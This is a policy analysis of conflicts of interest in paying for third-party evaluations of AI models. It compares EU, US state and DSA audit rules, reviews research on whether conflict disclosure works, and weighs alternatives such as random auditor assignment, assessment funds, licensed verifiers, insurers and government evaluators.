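The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, as well as testing the models themselves.

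The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model that has already been assessed. The second is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

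A search for an evaluator could fail because evaluators are scarce. It could also fail because the developer, which runs the search, offered too little money or time. A developer that uses either exception must justify it to the European AI Office, which gives the Office some protection against inadequate offers. A developer that does hire an evaluator must explain its choice to the Office and provide any available report from the evaluator, subject to confidentiality, though the public may get only a summary.

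The Code calls for evaluators to be independent, but it doesn't list services they can't sell or limit how long they can work for one developer. Breaking the Code isn't itself an offence. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the underlying duties in the AI Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act is stricter about "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, including some for biometric identification. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the system's maker, the maker's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't help design, develop or market high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgment. The rule on competitors covers evaluators owned by a developer's rival, which AEF-1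 does not.

The maker still usually chooses and pays the notified body, and many high-risk systems don't need one because their makers can assess them internally. The main duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Under the AI Act, a notified body that breaks the independence rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whereas the Illinois Act has no penalties for evaluators.

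### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU already requires some companies to pay for audits of themselves. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay at least once a year for an independent audit of their compliance with the act. A company that doesn't can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

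Under Article 37, the auditor can't have sold the platform non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't have done these audits for the platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must include a declaration of interests. The platform must publish the report, but can remove confidential information from the public version.

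The ban on consulting work for 12 months after the audit is important because an auditor could otherwise go easy on a platform in the hope of a contract. Neither the Illinois Act nor AB 1405 has an equivalent post-audit ban.

Platforms published the first audits in late 2024. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta both hired EY, the accounting firm that already audited their financial statements. Article 37 allows this because it restricts non-audit services, such as consulting, but not financial audits. The financial audit was EY's largest continuing relationship with each company, and a harsh report might have put that contract at risk.

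Even so, in the first audits, auditors concluded that platforms had failed to meet some of their duties, and the platforms had to publish those conclusions. This shows that an auditor can criticise the company that pays it when the law requires an audit and a published result. An auditor with no other ties to the company might still have found more.

The auditors' independence also mattered less where they had little room for judgment. Some of the DSA's duties are vague, and the platforms supplied benchmarks for judging their own compliance. An auditor in Illinois could face the same difficulty, because it will check a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. Some DSA auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones outsiders most wanted to know about.

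The table compares the main features of all these rules.

| Rule | Who must have an outside evaluation | Who chooses and pays | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody; large developers report any outside involvement | Developer | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
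| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | Client | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; it designates evaluators | Client, at market rates | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Company chooses; payment unspecified | None | Signed September 2026 |
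| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with two exceptions | Developer | None in the Code; 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | Fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Makers of some high-risk systems | Usually the maker | For the certifier, 3% of turnover or €15 million | Main duties from December 2027 at the earliest |
| DSA, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines, every year | Platform | 6% of turnover | First reports in late 2024 |

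### Worked example: an auditor that used to sell monitoring

Suppose a firm sells monitoring software to a developer in March 2028, and in June 2029 the developer hires the firm to audit its safety practices. The audit includes the software. The firm owns no shares in the developer, and its fee doesn't depend on the result.

| Rule | Effect on the hire | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Untouched | Developers don't have to describe an evaluator's other business |
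| Illinois SB 315 | Probably allowed, perhaps without disclosure | A completed sale may not be a "financial interest", and the duty to disclose covers the conflicts of individuals |
| AB 1405 | Barred if the firm built or ran the monitoring for the developer | Auditors can't evaluate their own work |
| SB 813 | Depends on the state's criteria | The firm could also do the work without a designation |
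| White House Accord | Untouched | No stated rule on other business |
| EU Code of Practice | No specific bar; partly disclosed | The developer must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Probably barred, if this were a certification of a high-risk system | The certifier can't have helped to develop the system |
| DSA, Article 37 | Allowed if the sale was complete in March 2028; barred if related services continued after June 2028 | The ban covers the 12 months before the audit |

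The DSA wouldn't normally apply to an AI developer, but its 12-month limit shows how much the details of a past sale matter. The firm sold the software 15 months before the audit. If it provided nothing after the sale, it could take the job. If the price included a year of support, the firm was still providing a related service in March 2029, within the 12-month limit, and couldn't take the job. A buyer who knows only that the firm sold monitoring "last year" can't tell which case applies.

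AB 1405 has no time limit on this point, since a firm is still checking its own work no matter how long ago it did it. But the rule covers work the auditor did "for the auditee", so a firm that sold the same standard software to 50 companies could argue that it designed the software for the market and not for this developer. The argument would be weaker if the firm's engineers had installed the software or adjusted its alerts. The general rule against ties that impair independence might still apply, especially if the firm hoped to sell an upgrade.

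The Illinois result is the most worrying because only Illinois would have required this audit. But the Act calls for an "independent" audit that follows generally accepted auditing standards, which usually bar auditors from checking their own work. A court might therefore forbid the hire even though the Act doesn't specifically ban it. Illinois could remove the doubt by copying California's rule on evaluating one's own work and requiring the firm to disclose what it sells to the developer as well as its employees' conflicts.

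### Which rules reach fees, bundles and intermediaries?

Contingent fees are the easiest problem to regulate, and Illinois, SB 813 and the DSA all ban them. AB 1405 doesn't mention them, but its general rule would probably cover a bonus for a clean report. None of these laws makes an evaluator of AI models publish how much it earned, though US public companies must publish what they pay their financial auditors.

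Bundling an evaluation with other services gets less attention. AB 1405, Article 31 and the DSA can all stop an evaluator from judging a service it sold to the same client. But their specific bans depend on whether the service is related to the evaluation, so an unrelated contract can fall outside them even if it is much larger. If a consulting firm earned $20 million a year from installing a developer's office software and $200,000 from auditing its safety, the DSA's ban on related services wouldn't apply. AB 1405's broad rule might apply if the state decided that $20 million was enough to impair the firm's independence.

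The laws rarely deal with intermediaries. The Illinois report must list everyone who worked on the audit, which should include a subcontractor's staff and their personal conflicts. But the ban on financial interests covers only the developer and the third party it retains. If a developer hired a compliance platform that subcontracted the audit to a firm the developer partly owns, the arrangement might comply. The Commission's detailed rules for DSA audits handle this better because each participating organisation must meet the independence conditions.

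AB 1405 covers people who offer or sell covered audits as well as those who do the testing, so a platform that resells these audits would have to register. If an evaluation counts as a covered audit, a hospital that buys it through a compliance platform could look up the platform and report misconduct to the state. But the law's specific rules concern an auditor's ties to its client, and they don't make the platform reveal its referral fees or markup.

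## Does disclosing a conflict of interest reduce the harm it does?

Most rules on conflicts of interest in AI evaluation, from AEF-1 to the Illinois audit law, rely at least partly on disclosure. Other fields rely on it too, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes it.

Disclosure could help in three ways. Readers who know that a developer paid for an evaluation can give it less weight. Buyers who know what each seller earns can choose better. And evaluators who know they will have to disclose a tie may avoid it. Researchers have tested all three ideas, but in studies that used jars of coins, mortgages and medical papers. A limited search found no study of how readers treat funding disclosures on AI evaluations, so the evidence below comes from other fields.

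### Do readers discount biased advice enough?

In the best-known experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005) asked students to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students, the advisers, examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator.

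An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and less for a worse guess. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted the estimator to be accurate. The others had a conflict of interest: they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Only some of the estimators with a conflicted adviser saw a note, in large bold type, about how the adviser earned money.

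The table gives the averages from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

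Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than they did without disclosure, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and their errors grew by about 30%.

Even an estimator who knew how much conflicted advisers usually exaggerate would have corrected too little when the conflict was disclosed. Without disclosure, advisers' suggestions were $3.32 above their own private estimates, so subtracting $3.32 would have recovered the private estimate, on average. With disclosure, advisers exaggerated by $7.10, and the same correction would have left the estimator $3.78 above the adviser's private estimate.

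Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. The first is strategic, since an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can inflate it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to behave badly because they think they have already behaved well. An adviser who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may think it is fair after warning them.

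Estimators have trouble correcting for bias because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50% too high or 50% too low for questions such as the population of the United States. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, but these warnings had no significant effect on their answers.

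One weakness of the coin experiment is that students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate. With disclosure, the average guess of $18.14 almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, but individual guesses varied widely. Cain's follow-up therefore used the sale prices of houses, which people estimated more accurately, and kept each estimator with the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time, disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly more.

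*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments. A later replication of the main experiment, which also used house prices, again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. It found little or no evidence that disclosure made estimators, the people being advised, less accurate. But when the researcher combined the results with the original study's, estimators earned less with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

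Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced advisers' bias where they thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. This is only partly reassuring for AI evaluation, because a paid evaluator's client is usually the developer. A norm of putting clients first could favour the developer over an insurer or hospital that relies on the report.

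An AI evaluator also has less freedom to exaggerate than an adviser who gives one number without reasons, at least when outsiders can repeat the evaluator's tests. When the evaluator bases its conclusion on evidence that the developer has redacted, its position is much closer to that of the advisers in the coin experiment.

### Do experts do better?

Regulators and insurers will read many AI evaluations, so they may handle disclosures better than students do. Scientific peer reviewers are a useful comparison because they are experts who repeatedly judge other people's work. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Some reviewers received the authors' disclosures before writing their reviews, while others reviewed the same papers without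 them.

The disclosures made no significant difference to reviewers' quality ratings. Papers with a disclosed conflict averaged 2.96 out of 5 from reviewers who saw the disclosure and 2.85 from those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so a large drop in ratings is unlikely. In a later survey, 78% of respondents remembered seeing the disclosures, so most of them hadn't simply missed them. They also said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them.

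This result is weaker evidence against disclosure than it seems. Only 22% of the papers with a disclosed conflict reported commercial funding. Others reported grants from governments or universities, which may not be a good reason to lower a rating. A reviewer can also read a paper's methods in full and may reasonably judge those instead of the funding. Someone reading a heavily redacted AI evaluation can't do that, so taking the evaluator's ties into account matters more.

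Experiments with doctors have had mixed results. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed 503 doctors abstracts of invented drug trials. According to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service, the doctors had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies, thought them less rigorous, and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. But in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a trial with Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding didn't affect how credible they found the results, despite their negative attitudes towards the industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on family doctors' confidence.

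John and colleagues suggest that such experiments may exaggerate the effect of disclosure because doctors who read several abstracts in a row notice that the funding differs and know they are supposed to distrust industry. Cain and Banker (2020) similarly argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments on advice that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An AI evaluator who wants to be invited back may honestly believe a lenient conclusion, which gives readers much less obvious signs of bias.

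The peer reviewers also had no instructions on what to do about a conflict. They could have recommended rejection, checked the methods more closely or asked for another expert. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors had conflicts of interest, gave its reviewers the full disclosure and required them to say whether the methods could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The paper cites research that disclosure makes reviewers scrutinise work more closely, but the trial at the medical journal doesn't support that claim. Even so, asking reviewers specific questions may well work better than disclosure alone.

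An insurer could decide in advance how to respond to a conflict, for example by requiring a second evaluation whenever the developer provides more than a quarter of the evaluator's income. Its staff would then not have to guess how much a 30% share biases a report. The insurer also loses money if it trusts a bad report, whereas a peer reviewer usually doesn't. However, it may learn slowly, since it may never find out which reports were wrong.

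The public is in a weaker position because few people will read a whole evaluation, and a short disclosure may even impress them. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that blog readers can take brief disclosures as a sign of expertise. A sentence such as "our staff worked inside OpenAI for four months" could have the same effect, although it describes both useful access and a possible source of bias.

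### The mortgage brokers' fees

Disclosure can also lead buyers to make worse choices. In 2002 the US housing department proposed requiring mortgage brokers to disclose what lenders paid them. A lender may pay a broker extra for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate, and officials worried that brokers were keeping this money without borrowers' knowledge. A direct lender could earn the same from the higher rate but wouldn't have had to disclose it.

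Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested the effect of disclosing mortgage brokers' pay in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, a study for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two invented loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender. Some customers also saw what the broker earned on its loan, but not what the lender earned on the other.

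When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of customers who saw no disclosure identified it as cheaper, compared with 63% to 72% of those who saw one. When asked which loan they would take, 16% to 27% of customers who saw a disclosure chose the more expensive one, compared with at most 3% of those who did not. The FTC's own wording was no more effective than the housing department's.

When the loans cost the same, at least 95% of customers who saw no disclosure recognised this, compared with about half of those who saw one. Most who got it wrong thought the direct lender was cheaper. They presumably treated the broker's payment as an extra cost, or assumed the direct lender earned nothing because they saw no figure for its earnings.

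The forms were shorter than real ones, so customers were more likely to read the disclosure. With real forms, fewer customers would notice it, and the harm would probably be smaller.

A hospital buying an AI evaluation could make the same mistake. Suppose a compliance platform charges $100,000, keeps $15,000 and spends $85,000 on testing. An evaluator offers the same $85,000 of testing directly for $105,000, and the other $20,000 covers sales staff and profit. If only the platform must disclose what it keeps, the hospital may pay $5,000 more to avoid a middleman. A better rule would make both sellers state the total price and how much of it pays for testing.

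This doesn't mean the platform should hide its fee. In the FTC experiment, customers could see what each loan cost, so knowing the broker's pay didn't help them work out which was cheaper. But a hospital can't easily see how good an evaluation is. If the platform earns more by choosing a cheaper evaluator, knowing its fee helps the hospital judge the quality it is likely to get.

Disclosure can also hurt evaluators that are more open than their rivals. Critics have used some of METR's own disclosures against it, such as its disclosure of one evaluator's job talks. An evaluator that publishes nothing gives critics less to quote, even if its ties are stronger. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examines the penalty that disclosure imposes on advisers whose advice is good. If disclosure is voluntary, this penalty gives evaluators a reason to disclose less.

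Better disclosure forms can help buyers. The same two economists later studied mortgage disclosures and, according to the FTC, found that redesigned forms significantly improved borrowers' ability to recognise what a loan would cost. The redesign focused on costs, which borrowers needed to know to make their decision. Similarly, an AI evaluation form should describe the tests, the access and any redactions as well as the payment.

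### Does disclosure deter conflicts?

Advisers in the coin experiment couldn't refuse their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse it. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled, while advisees could see only nine. An advisee earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the correct number.

The first of their three experiments gave every adviser a conflict of interest by paying them $5 if the advisee guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure again backfired, with advisers overstating the number by 92 on average when the advisee would learn about their incentive, compared with 29 when it stayed secret.

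In the second experiment, advisers could instead choose to earn $5 if the advisee was accurate. When their choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflict of interest, compared with only 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

The third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave a similar result. Mandatory disclosure reduced the share who accepted a conflict of interest from 39% to 16%. But it didn't make those who accepted one any more honest: they overstated the number by about 144 without disclosure and 146 with it. Advisees did better because fewer advisers had a conflict.

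Some advisers in the third experiment could choose whether to disclose. About 24% of them accepted the conflict of interest, which wasn't significantly different from the share under mandatory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure may have worked because advisees learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Without such a notice, people often don't notice that information is missing. Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't suspect that the studio is hiding something. A reader who sees "declined to answer" beside a question about funding gets a warning that they wouldn't get from a report with no funding section.

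These advisers gave up a chance at a few dollars, which is much easier than giving up a large contract. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure still works for bigger temptations, because a bigger payment also damages the recipient's reputation more. Studies of drug companies' payments to doctors only partly support this. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports that a US federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. An AI evaluator might likewise turn down a small speaking fee but keep a $2 million contract.

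Deterrence also works only when the evaluator can avoid the conflict. A small firm with no other income can't easily refuse a developer's fee, and even METR, which takes no such fees, needs developers for access to unreleased models. Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment matches these conflicts more closely, and it gives reason to worry that disclosure will make evaluators feel free to be lenient.

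### What a useful disclosure would look like

The evidence favours a standard form that every evaluator completes, including those with nothing to declare. If one evaluator reports that a developer provides 20% of its income, a reader needs the same figure from the others to know whether that is high. The form should record any refusal to answer, so that readers notice it.

A disclosure is most useful before someone makes a decision. The evaluator should know what it will have to disclose before it signs a contract, while it can still turn down the work or drop a conflicting service. A hospital should see the disclosure form before it chooses an evaluator. If it learns about a referral fee only from the finished report, it has already paid for the evaluation.

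Disclosure also works better when people can refuse a bad arrangement. An evaluator can turn a developer down only if it has enough other income. A hospital can buy from someone else, an insurer can refuse cover, and a regulator with the right powers can demand another evaluation. Responses like these could increase what the evaluator stands to lose from a lenient report in the repeat-business inequality. People who are exposed to a model's risks but never chose to use it cannot refuse, so disclosure protects them only if someone else acts on it.

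## Would it be better to change who pays and who chooses the evaluator?

Even perfect disclosure would let a developer choose and pay its own evaluator. A common fund, an insurer or a government could instead choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. The best evidence on whether that would help comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

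The audit system still worked badly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements. According to the companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

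The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 plants, while another 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the re-checks but not which readings the colleges would pick.
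- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed 29% of readings, and the new system cut these false passes by about 80%.

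In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. So the new system didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, which would explain this pattern. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

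The researchers tested all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can look for a lenient auditor. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor may not take the measurements. And a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can just keep the extra money.

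In the inequality for repeat business, random assignment makes p_f and p_u equal, because a harsh report no longer affects the auditor's chance of getting more work. Re-checks raise q, the chance of exposure, and bonuses raise L, what the auditor loses if exposed. Some evidence suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. When they began, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the earlier trend. But all the assigned auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

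Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. 3ie, which funds development research and helped pay for the experiment, says the regulator's revised scheme cited the study. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken over time if re-checkers began colluding with auditors.

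The result is strong evidence that the same auditor can behave differently when its client neither chooses nor pays it. It is less clear how much AI evaluation would gain from the same change. Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing measurements, and there is no sign of anything that blatant in AI. Pollution readings were also easier to check, because a college could repeat them with the same equipment, whereas two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive people.

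### A fund that developers pay into

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, this would be between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what large US companies pay for financial audits. A single $10 million contribution would be almost as much as METR received in total in 2024.

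Under this plan, an evaluator that criticised one developer would not lose its fee or its chance of further work from the fund. The developer could still grant access slowly or offer jobs to the evaluator's staff. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference, penalties for companies that retaliate, and rotation of evaluators after a set period.

The formula may need adjusting. A developer that rents its computing power has lower capital spending than one that builds its own data centres, so it could pay much less for evaluations of an equally dangerous model.

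A bigger problem is that developers might control the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, should bring together the founding contributors and provide the first money. But under the Forum's own guidance, developers decide when to involve outside assessors and how deeply. Contributors could also threaten to leave. If five developers paid equal shares and one objected to a harsh report, the fund would risk losing a fifth of its budget. Its managers might choose a gentler evaluator next time, even if the developer never asked them to.

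Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, shows the strengths and limits of this approach. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains that Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years. Separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a decision, but the board depends on Meta to add more when the trust runs low.

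A law could make the contributions compulsory. US public companies already have to pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, and they face legal action if they don't. A developer in a similar scheme could no longer threaten to leave. It could still lobby politicians to cut the fee, but that is slower and more visible than declining to renew a contract.

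### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As AI Frontiers describes the idea, governments would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The best-known version uses independent verification organisations (IVOs). For example, a government might require that a model give novices no meaningful help in making a pathogen, and leave each IVO to work out how to check this.

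The nonprofit Fathom is the main advocate of IVOs. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that governments lack the speed and technical expertise to regulate AI alone, and that traditional regulation tends to check whether companies followed procedures instead of whether the results were safe. Competing private verifiers could improve their tests without waiting for a new law.

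But if developers choose and pay their IVO, verifiers may compete by being lenient. An IVO needs its licence to stay in business, but the threat of losing it deters leniency only if the government can recognise leniency. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, yet auditors still passed a large share of the readings that were over the limit. Leniency would be even harder to spot in AI because a lenient IVO and a strict one could both go years without a catastrophe.

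*Key Institutional Considerations* would keep the licences but stop developers from choosing their evaluators. One body would decide which IVOs were qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers. When a model needed an evaluation, IVOs would bid by submitting a plan for it. The administrator would reject any bid with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staffing before comparing prices. Suppose three IVOs offered to test a model for cyberattack risk for $300,000, $500,000 and $800,000. If the cheapest had no secure computers, the administrator would reject its bid.

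The developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The IVO would receive its fee in stages for completing the planned work, whatever it found. If the developer refused to provide some evidence, an arbitrator could order it to. If the IVO still had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, it could report that, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

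The paper also suggests a partial equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks. Some forensic laboratories test their staff with simulated cases, which could, where possible, be mixed into routine work so that staff can't tell them from real ones. An IVO could similarly receive a model with a deliberately planted flaw. The paper opposes paying IVOs extra for finding more failures, which would reward exaggeration. Gujarat's bonuses avoided this problem by rewarding accuracy, and planted flaws might make a similar bonus possible in AI.

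This plan deals with the developer's choice of evaluator more thoroughly than the others, but it is the hardest to set up because most of the bodies it needs don't yet exist or have no authority over IVOs. It also wouldn't remove the "cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and developers' employees, on which the paper cites the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. If most evaluators share the developers' view of which risks matter, assigning another evaluator may not change the evaluation.

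In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), CDT warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even perfectly independent auditors wouldn't have fixed the law's narrow scope. If developers write the rules on what an evaluation covers, they can protect themselves without choosing the evaluator.

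### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance to IVOs that developers choose. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer, which might have to pay for any damage, could hire its own evaluator. A developer could still look for the least demanding insurer, but that insurer would be covering risks its premiums didn't account for.

Insurers also have a reason to make their customers safer. According to LawAI, a blog from the Institute for Law and AI, an insurer that has sold a policy benefits directly from any further reduction in risk, and car insurers have supported safety training and research into better headlights.

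Policy limits make this incentive weak for catastrophes. Suppose a flaw creates a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion accident, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected yearly loss is $500 million for society but only $10 million for the insurer. An $8 million evaluation that halved the risk would save society $250 million on average but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't buy it.

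Insurers may also exclude AI altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. An insurer facing large, unpredictable losses must keep more capital in reserve, which limits how much cover it can sell.

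A law could require a minimum amount of cover, and developers could raise some of it from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but can lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could cover losses too large for ordinary insurers. Investors would want an estimate of how likely the disaster was, and if the developer chose and paid the firm that made the estimate, the original conflict of interest would return.

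Insurers may not know enough to judge AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether their claimed safety controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. They struggled early on partly because most companies hid attacks they weren't legally required to report, according to another LawAI post. Insurers probably couldn't price AI risks well until reporting AI incidents became compulsory.

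Insurers would still have some interest in reassuring results. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* says that wider use of AI gives them a new market, and presents this as a reason to trust them to balance safety and adoption. That may be right for common, moderate losses, which insurers would pay for, but the argument is weaker for losses their policies exclude.

### Government evaluators

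A government evaluator with a legal right to test models wouldn't need a developer's money or permission. The usual objection, which Fathom makes, is that governments can't hire enough experts. Fathom wants private verifiers (IVOs) to do the work instead. *Key Institutional Considerations* also gives political shifts, limited funding and salary caps as reasons to keep even the body that licenses IVOs at some distance from government.

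Private evaluators are short of resources too. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes the whole field as "dramatically under-resourced", so moving the work from government to private firms would not remove the shortage, although private firms can usually raise pay more easily.

A government can charge developers without letting them choose the evaluator. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. The agency decides whether a drug is safe, and a company that dislikes the decision can't take its fee to another regulator. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo an independent review at the firm's expense, and can appoint the reviewer itself. An AI regulator with a similar power could hire outside experts instead of keeping them all on staff.

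Fees wouldn't protect a government evaluator from political pressure. A minister who wants a national AI company to succeed could press for a quick, favourable evaluation, and a minister who dislikes the company could press for a harsh one. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders would help. So would having agencies in two countries evaluate the same model, because a politician who controls one agency may have no power over the other.

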